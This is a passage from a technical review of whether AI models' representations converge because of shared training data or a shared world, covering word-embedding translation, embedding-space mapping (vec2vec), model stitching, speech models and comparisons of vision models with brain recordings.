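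The table shows what developers have disclosed about the training data of the models that Huh and colleagues compared.

| Models | Training data | Link to Common Crawl or Wikipedia | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | ROOTS, a multilingual text collection | Over a third comes from Common Crawl; also includes Wikipedia | Little, though some parts have restricted access |
| LLaMA | Seven text sources | 82% from Common Crawl, 4.5% from Wikipedia | The dataset itself |
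| OpenLLaMA (original version) | RedPajama | The same seven sources as LLaMA | Little |
| ImageNet-21K classifiers | About 14 million labelled photographs | No direct link; the pictures come from web searches | Little |
| MAE | The smaller ImageNet-1K set, without labels | No direct link; the pictures come from web searches | Little |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images, including ImageNet | Probably Common Crawl | The name of the web archive and the selected images |
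| CLIP | Images with text from the web | Common Crawl for versions trained on LAION; unknown for OpenAI's version | OpenAI's dataset; the paper doesn't say which version it used |

The three language families are less independent than they appear. *RedPajama* (2024) explains that its builders tried to recreate LLaMA's training data, including a similar filter for pages that Wikipedia might cite. OpenLLaMA also copies LLaMA's architecture. If LLaMA and OpenLLaMA show the same trend, they hardly count as two separate confirmations.

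LLaMA trained on its Wikipedia text about two and a half times but on most other text only once, so it is more likely to have memorised any test captions in the Wikipedia text. Touvron and colleagues removed links and formatting from the articles but don't say whether picture captions remained.

The image models share data too. DINOv2's training set contains ImageNet, which also supplied the pictures for MAE and the ImageNet-21K classifiers. Huh and colleagues tested versions of CLIP fine-tuned on part of ImageNet as well.

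None of this overlap directly links the image models to the language models. Pictures and text from the same web pages could still have given DINOv2 and LLaMA a similar mix of subjects, but nobody outside Meta can check how many pages the two training sets share.

### Models that learn from other models

Models can also share data indirectly. When a developer trains a model on text that another developer's model generated, the new model may learn some of the patterns in the older model's training documents without processing those documents. Mansour and Heckel found evidence that such patterns survive in generated text. They gave their classifier, which they had trained on the original corpora, text generated by models that had each learned from one corpus. The classifier usually identified which corpus a model had learned from.

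Mansour and Heckel also compared answers from seven popular chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Most were easy to tell apart, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave unusually similar answers to prompts from OpenHermes. They take this as a hint that DeepSeek used GPT-4o's answers for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. The two companies could also have arrived at a similar style separately. The test compared the wording of answers, not the models' internal representations.

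Chat models can also influence a corpus without writing any of it. The developers of DCLM-Baseline and Olmo 3 used GPT-4's answers as examples of good text, so their filters probably favour web pages that resemble those answers. Developers can add model-written text directly as well. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared several kinds of such text with Common Crawl, which covered a somewhat wider range of tokens. So models trained on model-written text might become more alike simply because their data are less varied.

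None of these studies measures how much model-written text goes into current models, so the size of the effect is unknown. It should be small in the original experiment, because LLaMA's web pages date from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Olmo 3's web pages go up to the end of 2024, when the web contained much more model-written text. If newer models turn out to be more alike than older ones, researchers will have to rule out model-written text as the cause before they attribute the similarity to greater ability or to the world itself.

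Distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs or representations of a teacher network, is a more direct route. Shang and colleagues measured its effect on an image classifier, using CLIP as the teacher. They compared the directions from one input to another in the two networks' deep layers. The similarity of these directions rose from 0.48 to 0.62 when the student copied CLIP's representations, and to 0.74 when it copied CLIP's table of similarities between inputs. The second method trains the student to match relations between inputs, so a large rise is unsurprising, but the result shows how much a teacher can add to a similarity score.

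Oquab and colleagues trained the largest DINOv2 model and then distilled the smaller ones from it, so the different sizes are not separate attempts to learn from the same pictures. One model can also influence what another learns if researchers use it to choose the other's training data. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) used a training set of about 161 million images, five sixths of which were found by using DINOv2 to search a pool of two billion.

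### A ceiling and a floor

Since even the best records leave gaps, the cleanest test is to train new models on known data. The ceiling is the similarity between two models with the same design and training documents but different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's initial settings and the order of its training examples. The floor is the chance score from shuffled test inputs. Researchers then train a third model on different documents and compare it with the first. The share of the similarity that survives is

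surviving share = (score with different data − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

As an invented example, suppose the ceiling is 0.80, the floor is 0.20, and two models trained on different data score 0.65. The surviving share is (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%.

Two models trained on exactly the same documents score 0.80, which is the ceiling for models trained on different data. A score of 0.65 is 0.35 below a perfect score, but changing the data accounts for only 0.15 of that gap. Without the ceiling, a reader might conclude that 35% of the similarity is unexplained by anything the models have in common. If the ceiling were 0.70, the same score would mean that more than 90% of the similarity remains when the data changes.

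The calculation is fair only if nothing but the documents changes. All the models need the same amount of training data, since less data could make representations noisier and less alike. The models trained on different data should also have different seeds, because models that start from the same weights may stay more alike. Training several models on each dataset shows how much scores vary by chance. With the ceiling and floor from the first example, an error of 0.03 in the middle score changes the surviving share by five percentage points.

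Researchers also have to remove copies before dividing a corpus. The developers of Olmo 3 found that 67% of their filtered web documents were exact duplicates of others, which means each distinct text appeared about three times on average. If every text appeared exactly three times, randomly assigning each copy to one of two halves would put 75% of the texts in both. Even a search for near-copies would miss two news articles that report the same press release in different words.

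If 75% of the similarity survived, that would count against the strict form of the shared-data explanation. It would not count against the looser form if both sets of documents came from Common Crawl, because both models would still have learned from the same web. Some of the surviving similarity could also come from the networks' shared design, since shuffling the inputs removes only chance agreement.

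A second comparison, with text that was never on the web, would help. The scores below are again invented.

| What the second model trained on | Score | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|
| The same documents, with a different seed | 0.80 | 100% |
| Different documents from the same crawl | 0.65 | 75% |
| Documents that were never on the web | 0.50 | 50% |

Here, shared documents would account for up to a quarter of the similarity above chance, and the shared web for up to another quarter. The remaining half could come from shared human habits, the world or the networks' design. These are upper limits because text from outside the web may also cover different subjects or come from a different period. Old novels don't mention smartphones, for example, so some of the second drop could come from differences in what the texts describe.

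Researchers can't carry out this test properly on existing large models because, as Shang and colleagues admit, "complete independence of training data is unattainable". They call models "independently trained" when the models have different architectures, objectives, training procedures and methods of selecting data, even if many of the training documents are the same.

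## Comparing language models trained on different text

The earliest tests of this kind used word embedding models, which learn one vector per word. A researcher can train one model on English text and another on Spanish text. The two sets of text share almost no sentences, so if both models arrange their words similarly, shared sentences can't be the reason.

### Matching the words of two languages

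Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word embedding models on English, Spanish and Czech text. They then looked for a single linear map that turns the vectors of one language into those of another.

The invented vectors for "dog", "cat" and "jellyfish" show how this works. Suppose model A was trained on English and model B on Spanish. A dictionary pairs "dog" (4, 1) with "perro" (−1, 4) and "cat" (4, 2) with "gato" (−2, 4). A quarter turn, which changes (x, y) into (−y, x), maps both English vectors to their Spanish counterparts. The same turn maps "jellyfish" (0, 5) to (−5, 0), the vector for "medusa", even though that word wasn't in the dictionary.

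Real vectors have hundreds of numbers and never fit exactly. Mikolov and colleagues took the 5,000 most frequent words of one language, translated them with Google Translate, and chose the map W that minimises

Σ ‖W x_i − z_i‖²

where x_i is the vector of a word and z_i is the vector of its translation. They tested W on the next 1,000 words, counting a translation as correct if its vector was the nearest one to the mapped vector. From English, this worked for 33% of words into Spanish and 27% into Czech. Choosing the word with the most similar spelling worked for 13% and 5%. With several billion words of Google News text, accuracy from English to Spanish rose to 53%.

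Mikolov and colleagues explained the match by arguing that all common languages share concepts "grounded in the real world", such as a cat being smaller than a dog. They gave this shared-world explanation eleven years before the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. But English and Spanish news also report many of the same events, so the two models learned from similar samples of the world.

Later researchers got better translations by restricting W to rotations. A rotation preserves inner products, so if it maps one language's word vectors onto another's, the two models must have similar kernels. Word vectors also reflect PMI, so under the idealised argument, two languages should have similar arrangements of vectors when their words co-occur in similar patterns.

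Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, found the rotation without any dictionary:

1. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell rotated English vectors from Italian ones. The rotation changes until the discriminator can no longer do so reliably.
2. The researchers collect pairs of frequent words that are now each other's nearest neighbours and treat these pairs as a dictionary.
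3. They calculate the rotation that best fits this dictionary.
4. When they look up translations, they lower the scores of words that lie close to a great many others, since such words would otherwise turn up as the answer too often.

A method that matched English and Italian words using only the shapes of their two clouds of vectors translated 66.2% of the English test words correctly into Italian, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used a dictionary.

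The result is hard to reconcile with the strict form of the shared-data explanation. It is much easier to reconcile with the looser form, because the vectors came from the English and Italian Wikipedias, which cover many of the same subjects in a similar style.

### When the subjects differ

In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018), Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić tested how much the matching depends on similar text. They used 1.1 million sentences per language from each of three sources: Wikipedia, European Parliament proceedings and medical documents. When the English and Spanish vectors came from the same kind of text, the method of Conneau and colleagues worked well, translating 46.5% of words correctly on Wikipedia, for example. When the two languages came from different kinds of text, accuracy was close to zero.

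This first looks like strong evidence for the looser shared-data explanation, because the match seems to need the same sample of subjects in both corpora. However, the same-source pairs were also unusually alike, since the European Parliament publishes its proceedings in translation and Søgaard and colleagues describe Wikipedia as near-parallel.

However, accuracy also fell to zero when only the algorithm changed. With vectors trained on the full Wikipedias using an algorithm called skip-gram for both languages, the method correctly translated 81.9% of words from English to Spanish. When the Spanish vectors came instead from CBOW, a closely related algorithm, it translated none correctly, although those vectors were of normal quality on other tests. A score of zero can therefore mean that the method failed to find a good rotation, even if one exists.

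Søgaard and colleagues often got the method to work by giving it the words that both languages spell identically and skipping the discriminator. Accuracy rose from 0.07% to 43% for English to Greek and from 0.09% to 28% for English to Finnish. This version also gave decent results for many of the pairs that combined different kinds of text. Word vectors from parliamentary debates and from an encyclopedia thus share some structure, but too little for a method that starts with no known word pairs.

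The mismatch is harder to interpret because medical documents and parliamentary debates use words in different senses and record different facts. The shared-world explanation therefore also predicts a poorer match between the representations learned from them. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need two sources that draw on the same facts but select and describe them differently.

### Too little text

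Models can also differ because they haven't learned enough. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, showed this by matching words between two English models trained with the same algorithm, one on all of English Wikipedia and the other on a smaller part of it. Frequent words all matched themselves only when the smaller part had at least a million sentences, and rarer words needed five million.

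Many languages have small Wikipedias, and training on so little text can make a language seem more different from English than it is. Spanish is usually easy to match with English, and Quechua is very hard. But when Vulić and colleagues cut the Spanish Wikipedia to the size of the Quechua one, about 400,000 words, Spanish was no easier to match than Quechua.

They also tried to explain why Basque matches English less well than Spanish does. The scores below are the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct translation among the candidates, so a perfect score is 1.

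| Text | English–Spanish | English–Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Random samples of equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Samples of equal size on the same topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| The same samples, with words reduced to their base forms | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

Vulić and colleagues conclude that differences between languages explain less of the mismatch than researchers had assumed. The shrinking gap between Spanish and Basque is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because most of the reduction came in the last step, when the Spanish score fell by 0.130 and the Basque score didn't improve. Matching the topics of the two samples made almost no difference, although both still came from Wikipedia.

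The English–English result matters more for the two explanations because it shows that sharing documents doesn't by itself make two models alike. Each model also needs enough text to learn stable vectors. A low score between models trained on different text could therefore reflect a shortage of text, so it is useful to have the score between models trained on the same text as a ceiling.

Some mismatches between languages come from differences in how their speakers categorize things. Spanish speakers use "dedo" for both fingers and toes, so no English word has quite the same position. Vulić and colleagues think such cases are relatively rare.

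### Translating between text encoders

Text encoders turn a whole passage into one vector, usually so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. Jha, Zhang and colleagues adapted dictionary-free matching to these encoders in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). Their method, vec2vec, translates one encoder's vectors into another's without using any passage that both have encoded. Someone who stole a database of vectors could use vec2vec to recover information about the original texts.

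The procedure is as follows:

1. Encoder A processes a million short passages, and encoder B processes a different million from the same dataset.
2. For each encoder, a small network converts its vectors into a common space. Another small network converts vectors from the common space back into that encoder's own space.
3. All these networks train together to meet several conditions. A vector that goes into the common space and back should return unchanged. So should one that goes from A's space to B's and back again. Two vectors that are close before translation should still be close afterwards.
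4. Discriminators try to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translation improves until they fail.
5. To test the result, the researchers translate A's vector for a new passage and look for the nearest among B's vectors for 8,192 passages. The translation is correct if the nearest vector belongs to the same passage.

Jha and colleagues tested five encoders in all 20 directions, from each encoder to each of the others. Each encoder starts from a pretrained language model, called its backbone. GTR uses T5, Granite uses RoBERTa, and GTE, Stella and E5 all use BERT.

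| Share of passages matched correctly | Different backbones (14 directions) | Same backbone (6 directions) |
|---|---|---|
| No translation, Wikipedia passages | 0% | 99–100% |
| vec2vec, Wikipedia passages | 82–100% | 99–100% |
| vec2vec, 800 tweets | 53–100% | 91–100% |
| vec2vec, 8,192 medical records | 1–60% | 46–100% |

In the first row, GTE, Stella and E5 match almost perfectly without any translation, so their axes already point the same way. Separate training wouldn't produce this alignment. The three models almost certainly started from the same pretrained backbone weights, so their agreement shouldn't count as convergence between independent models.

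The 14 directions between different backbones are the most informative test, and their scores on Wikipedia passages are far above the roughly 0.01% expected from guessing. But these encoders may have learned from many of the same pages. The original BERT learned from English Wikipedia and books, and the original T5 learned from the Common Crawl corpus C4. Jha and colleagues describe the encoders' training datasets as different but don't measure how much they overlap. Their experiment varies the passages used to train the translator but not the data used to train the encoders.

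The same problem affects Jha and colleagues' argument from unfamiliar text. They trained the translator only on Wikipedia passages, yet the translated vectors of medical records preserved terms such as "alveolar periostitis", which never occurs in those passages. They take this as evidence of a universal representation. But the encoders were trained on much larger datasets, and both may have learned the term from the same web pages.

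On medical records, the translator usually fails to find the right record. In the worst case, translation from GTR to E5, the correct record ranked 1,414th on average, compared with about 4,096th for random guessing. The translated vectors still pointed in roughly the right direction, so the translator probably found the right kind of record but not the exact one. Similarly, Koepke and colleagues found that, for pictures and captions, models agreed more on broad categories than on details. Medical records may also be harder to tell apart than encyclopedia passages, since E5 had trouble with them even when the other encoder shared its backbone.

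*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced vec2vec's method with something close to a rotation. It sorts each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters, then pairs the two encoders' clusters by comparing how similar the clusters are to one another within each space. It repeats this 30 times, uses the paired clusters as reference points to find roughly corresponding passages, fits a rotation to those passages, and refines it. On Wikipedia text, it matched 96–100% of passages correctly in every direction. It took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

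The simpler method is better evidence of convergence because a rotation can only reveal similarities that both spaces already contain, whereas a flexible network might distort one space to fit the other. However, after Dar subtracted each encoder's average vector, vectors translated between encoders with different backbones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.6 with the true ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. That is close enough to pick the right passage out of thousands, but it leaves much of each vector unexplained.

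### Adding a second language

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) varied only the training text across 40 language models, each with 310 million parameters and the same design, tokenizer and training recipe. Some models learned only English, while the others also learned Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

To compare two models, the researchers rotated one to fit the other on 3,000 common English words. They then tested 1,000 other English concepts on 50 contrasts, such as red and white. For each contrast, they drew a line from one word to the other and measured where a concept such as "wedding dress" fell along it in each model. They averaged the disagreement between the two models and subtracted the disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random seeds. A result above zero means the second language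 changed the English concepts more than chance differences between training runs would.

| What the two models had in common | Same English documents | Separate English documents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English text | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total amount of text, so the bilingual model had half as much English | 0.53 | 0.32 |

These are medians over the eight languages. The excess was positive for every language in all four comparisons, though some estimates were imprecise. The figure for ordinary variation comes from only three pairs of English-only models. The differences were largest in the middle layers.

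Comparing the table's columns tests the strict form of the shared-data explanation, which is that models agree mainly because they learned from the same documents. If that were true, training on separate English documents should have greatly increased the disagreement. It barely rose in the first row and fell in the second. The separate documents still came from the same source, so this result doesn't count against the looser form.

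The excess shows that training data affect how a model represents even concepts it could have learned entirely from English. A Chinese text and an English text describe the same world, but their writers have different habits and associations, and the bilingual model learns both. The shared-world explanation can account for some of this, since two descriptions may record different facts. It would be harder to defend if models' representations kept growing less similar as the models learned more of each language, but small models trained on about 50 million tokens of English can't show whether that happens.

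Mukherjee and colleagues also leave open how much the content of the second language matters. A model of fixed size that has to fit two languages may change how it represents English simply to make room for the other. A useful control would be a bilingual model whose second language is English with every word replaced by an invented one. Any shift in that model's English representations could not come from differences in how speakers of another language describe things.

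### Speech models with no recordings in common

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) investigated why people adopted from abroad as children keep traces of a language they can no longer speak. They simulated this with speech recognition models that learned English, French or German from about 1,000 hours of recordings each. To measure the traces, they needed to know how similar two models are when they have learned different languages.

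The researchers therefore used RSA on 500 new speech samples to compare models with "entirely non-overlapping training data coming from separate domains". The similarity between these models was the low reference point, and the similarity between models that had learned the same language from different random seeds was the high one. In the early layers, the two reference points were so close for some pairs of languages that dividing by their difference made one of the analyses too noisy to interpret, so the researchers left the high reference out of that calculation.

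In those layers, replacing every recording and even the language hardly reduced the similarity, so shared documents can't explain it. The similarity might instead come from a shared world, because human mouths and throats produce many of the same sounds in all three languages. Plantinga and colleagues mention this as a likely cause. But all the recordings came from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech, and all the models had the same architecture. The researchers had no need to compare untrained networks, so the effect of the architecture is unknown.

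The simulated adoptees were models that learned one language and then switched to another. A model that switched from German to French soon lost its ability to recognise German, but its first four layers remained slightly more similar to those of German-only models than a French-only model's were. A model that started with English instead of German showed nearly as much of this extra similarity, and the two error ranges overlapped. Early training data can therefore have a lasting effect on a representation, although the RSA results didn't distinguish the effect of German from that of a related language.

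### Architecture compared with data

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* compares three models with one-directional attention, from Alibaba, Microsoft and Mistral AI, with Google's FLAN-T5. The three models had higher CKA with each other than with FLAN-T5. The paper concludes that, by this measure, architecture predicts similarity better than the developer or the source of the training data does.

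In the paper's second test, a small network learned from paired examples to convert one model's vectors into another's, then tried to pick the matching question out of 20. It was right 45–50% of the time between models with one-directional attention. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 it was right 5% of the time, the same as guessing.

This is weak evidence about the role of training data. FLAN-T5, the only model with a different architecture, also had a different training objective and training text, so any of these could have made it differ from the others. Different developers may also have trained on many of the same web pages. With 20 test questions, a measured accuracy of 45% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 25% to 65%. The November 2026 version of the paper calls the evidence from neighbour overlap inconclusive.

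Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained three types of language model (a transformer, Mamba and RWKV) on the same text in the same order. From the 80th training step onwards, the probabilities that the three types gave to words in new sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93, so architecture made little difference to these models' predictions when the training data was the same.

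One study compared models trained on two corpora, OpenWebText and The Pile, using more than 1,400 snapshots saved during training. All the models went through similar phases. Early on, their predictions mostly followed how common each word is. Later they followed how often a word comes after the previous word, then after the previous two, and so on. Word frequency, the frequency of these short sequences, and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

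The similar phases on two corpora are weak evidence against the shared-data explanation. Michaelov and colleagues took the counts for each model from the corpus it had learned from, so the models were alike in following the statistics of their own training text. They would presumably do the same with text about an imaginary world. The two corpora also resemble each other. OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to, and The Pile includes a collection assembled in the same way.

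Similar predictions also don't guarantee similar representations, as Nielsen and colleagues proved. The study therefore shows that language models learn in a similar order, but not whether they end up with similar kernels.

### Text from outside the web

None of these language-model experiments compares the representations of a model trained on web pages with those of a model trained on text written for other purposes. The experiments with word vectors from parliamentary debates and medical documents come closest.

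In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained models that would suit such a comparison. They trained one group on the 1911 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the other on BabyLM 2026, a mixture that includes speech to children, dialogue and simplified Wikipedia articles. Both groups used the same architectures and training recipes, and each included models trained on 10 million and 37 million words.

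Training on the two corpora produced different strengths. BabyLM models were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in all 20 comparisons. In 18 of 20, Britannica models were better at keeping track of objects that a text describes as moving between boxes. The two groups were about equal on a test of basic knowledge about the world.

Vaira and colleagues measured the models' skills rather than their representations, and models with different skills could still have similar kernels. For example, two models could both place "dog" nearer to "cat" than to "jellyfish" but differ in how well they follow a long paragraph. The models' equal scores on world knowledge might arise because their training texts describe the same world, or because both models are small and know equally little.

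Researchers could now measure how similar the two groups are. They could also compare models trained on other kinds of text, each of which would remove a different part of what web-trained models share.

| Training text for the second model | What would differ from ordinary web text | What could still make the models alike |
|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text | Many of the documents and the mix of sources | Much of this text is also on the web |
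| Historical text | The documents, their period and many of their subjects | Facts that haven't changed, and lasting habits of description |
| A printed encyclopedia | The style, and the choice of subjects by editors | Editors and web authors may find the same things worth describing |
| Text written by another language model | The documents and their wording | The model that wrote it probably learned from the web |

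Historical text would be the most useful of these for testing whether the similarity comes from shared web data or from the world the text describes. If a model trained only on books from before 1911 arranged animals, colours and months much as a web-trained model does, the modern web couldn't be the cause. Low similarity would be harder to interpret, since the older books would also leave out many subjects and might provide too little training text.

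The *Britannica* corpus, at 37 million words, may have this last problem. In the English–English experiment, frequent words needed a million sentences, or very roughly 27 million words, to match perfectly, and rarer words needed five times as much text. By that standard, the corpus may be large enough for a frequent word like "dog" but not for a rarer one like "jellyfish". Language models may need more or less text than word embedding models do, so researchers would first have to compare *Britannica* models that differ only in their random seeds.

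## Comparing vision models trained on different images

Text collections from outside the web tend to be small, but satellites and microscopes produce millions of images. A vision model can learn from these images without labels or captions, so researchers can replace all the images it trains on while keeping its design and training objective the same.

### Joining two networks

Model stitching, an early method for comparing vision models, joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another. In the earlier example of two invented models, B's vectors are a quarter turn away from A's, so B's last layers can't use A's vectors directly. A small extra layer between the two parts could make that turn. If the joined network then works well, A's first layers must supply the information B's last layers use.

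Lenc and Vedaldi introduced these stitching layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They used AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three other layers. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Lenc and Vedaldi replaced one to five of AlexNet's convolutional layers with those of a second network and trained only the stitching layer, using labelled ImageNet pictures. The second network had been trained on ImageNet, on the scene photographs in Places, or on both.

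AlexNet on its own mislabelled 43% of the test pictures. The joined networks had these error rates:

| Layers replaced | Second network trained on ImageNet | On both | On Places | Extra error with Places instead of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% | 0 points |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% | 1 point |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% | 4 points |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% | 8 points |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% | 15 points |

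Without a stitching layer, the error was above 99%. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that the first two layers are generic, while the fifth is more specific to the task.

Both networks in the ImageNet column learned from the same pictures, so that column serves as a ceiling. With five layers replaced, accuracy was 50% at the ceiling and 35% with Places, so about 70% of the accuracy above chance remained after the change of data. Accuracy with untrained layers would be a better baseline than chance, but Lenc and Vedaldi did not measure it. If it were 20%, for example, only half of the accuracy above that baseline would have remained.

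The two collections differ in their labels as well as their pictures. Training a network to name scenes does little to make it distinguish dog breeds, as ImageNet's categories require, so the 15 points can't be attributed to the pictures alone. Both collections also consist of photographs from the web, so the remaining compatibility could still come from shared web data.

### Networks with no training pictures in common

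Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to test their "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful networks learn similar representations. They measured the stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus the error of the network that supplies its last layers.

The researchers first checked that the stitching layer wasn't doing the learning itself. When they replaced a trained network's first layers with untrained ones, the penalty was high, especially if they replaced many layers. A low penalty after replacing one or two layers is therefore weaker evidence of shared learning than a low penalty after replacing many.

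In one experiment on CIFAR-10, researchers joined pairs of networks that had the same design but different random starting points. The performance penalty from joining them was close to zero at every layer, and the result was similar when the two networks had been trained on separate sets of images. This counts against the strict form of the shared-data explanation but not the looser one, because both sets were drawn from the same collection, with the same ten categories.

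Changing the training objective also made little difference. Networks trained on ImageNet without labels were compatible at every layer with one trained with labels, with a penalty of at most about five percentage points. When Bansal and colleagues trained a network only to tell animals from objects, the first half of its layers worked about as well in a standard CIFAR-10 classifier as the classifier's own. Later layers depended more on the labels, so labels may well explain part of the loss that Lenc and Vedaldi found in the fifth layer.

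### Compatible but not necessarily similar

Stitching and CKA can give different results. For one pair of CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with labels and one without, the stitching penalty never exceeded three points, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. Bansal and colleagues see this as an advantage of stitching, because it ignores features that don't help with the task. Appending 1,000 random numbers to every vector would lower CKA, but a stitching layer could discard them.

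In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues later classified stitching as a measure of compatibility, not similarity, citing *Model Stitching* (2023) for the distinction. A linear stitching layer can stretch a space, so two networks can be compatible even if their kernels differ.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts two ways of training the extra layer. Task loss matching, which both earlier papers used, trains it to produce correct answers, while direct matching trains it to reproduce the other network's vectors. Lenc and Vedaldi tried both objectives on a layer meant to undo the effect of turning pictures upside down. From the third convolutional layer onwards, training for correct answers gave fewer classification errors than training to reproduce the original vectors, but matched those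 vectors less closely. A joined network can therefore classify well using vectors that differ from the ones its last layers normally receive.

### Source, variety and quantity

Training sets can differ in the source of their images, the range of subjects, or the number of images. Most comparisons change several of these at once.

| Comparison | Source | Variety | Number of pictures | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
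| Separate sets from CIFAR-10 | Same | Same | Same | Same categories |
| 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 | Same | Similar | Different | Same categories |
| ImageNet or Places | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Everyday, satellite or cell images | Different | Different | Same | None |

The second comparison, also by Bansal and colleagues, varies only the number of training pictures. They took the first layers of networks trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000 pictures and joined them to the last layers of a network trained on 10,000. Layers trained on 25,000 pictures improved that network's performance. The first few layers worked about equally well regardless of the number of pictures, but the middle layers were much worse when trained on fewer. More pictures from one source thus produced representations that were better and still compatible. Both explanations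 predict this, because more pictures from CIFAR-10 are also a better sample of whatever CIFAR-10 shows.

The effect of image variety is less clear. Ciernik and colleagues tested four network designs and found that similarity between models was more consistent across test sets for the versions trained on Places than for those trained on ImageNet. This doesn't show that the Places models were more alike, since a pair can be consistently dissimilar. When one model in each pair was trained on ImageNet and the other on Places, consistency varied about as much as it did among ImageNet models.

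Another comparison by Ciernik and colleagues suggests that variety affects broad and fine structure differently. Models trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,800 categories, were more consistent than models trained on the 1,000-category version when the score emphasised close neighbours, but less consistent when the score was global. The researchers suggest that telling narrow categories apart requires finer detail. However, all the ImageNet-21K models learned from labels, while many of the others did not, so the training objective could also explain the difference.

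The fourth comparison in the table changes the source much more drastically and uses human brains as the point of reference.

### How to compare a model with a brain

People don't learn to see by training on Common Crawl, so shared training documents can't explain why a model resembles a brain. According to López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis would predict that as models converge on a representation of the world, they also become more like brains, which represent the same world.

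Most studies test this with an encoding model. Researchers show a person and a network the same pictures while a scanner records the person's brain activity, often with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of the brain called voxels. They fit a linear map from the network's vectors to each voxel's activity, then use it to predict the response to new pictures. The encoding score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity.

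Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) made controlled comparisons among 224 vision models in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. The training images affected how well a model matched human visual cortex more than its architecture or training objective did. Models with clearly different representations could also predict brain activity about equally well, and the researchers warned that the usual methods of comparing models with brains may be too flexible. Like a stitching layer, a linear map can pick out the useful parts of a representation and ignore the rest.

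In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found that networks with different designs, tasks and training data share a set of dimensions, and that these shared dimensions match the brain best. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them hardly changed its similarity to the brain. The resemblance between models and brains may therefore involve only a small part of what either represents.

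More data doesn't always make a model match the brain better. Among the studies of language models that López-Cardona and colleagues review, one found that training on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, gave nearly the same match as training on billions. Another compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and found that the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Larger models produce longer vectors, which give the linear map more features to predict from, so size can raise an encoding score without any better learning.

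### Everyday photographs, satellite images and cells

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained three copies of DINOv3 Large from scratch. This vision transformer has 300 million parameters and learns without labels. Each copy learned from 10 million images of one type, with the same training settings:

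- Everyday images came from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet.
- Satellite images were a random sample from the company Maxar, with each pixel covering 0.6 metres of ground.
- Cell images came from fluorescence microscopes and showed structures such as nuclei and mitochondria.

The researchers compared the models with fMRI recordings from eight people looking at photographs of natural scenes. They also used magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four people. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows when a response occurs more precisely than fMRI does. Besides the encoding score, the researchers calculated a spatial score and a temporal score. The spatial score is high if a model's earlier layers best predict responses in brain areas close to the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex. The temporal score is high if earlier layers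 best predict earlier responses.

Training raised all three scores for all three types of image. The model trained on everyday images scored highest on each. It was better than the other two at predicting both the primary visual cortex and a prefrontal area involved in later processing. The satellite and cell models partly matched the early visual areas, which Raugel and colleagues attribute to simple statistical patterns that all three types of image share.

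The scores are modest. For the largest DINOv3 model, which was trained on 1.7 billion everyday images, the average correlation across voxels rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after, and the best voxel reached 0.45. Model size had a smaller effect than training. The average was 0.096 for a model with 21 million parameters and 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion.

Longer training also improved the match to brain activity. The largest model reached half its final encoding score after about 2% of its training, and it came to match early visual areas sooner than prefrontal ones. These results don't isolate the effect of more images, because longer training also gives the network more updates.

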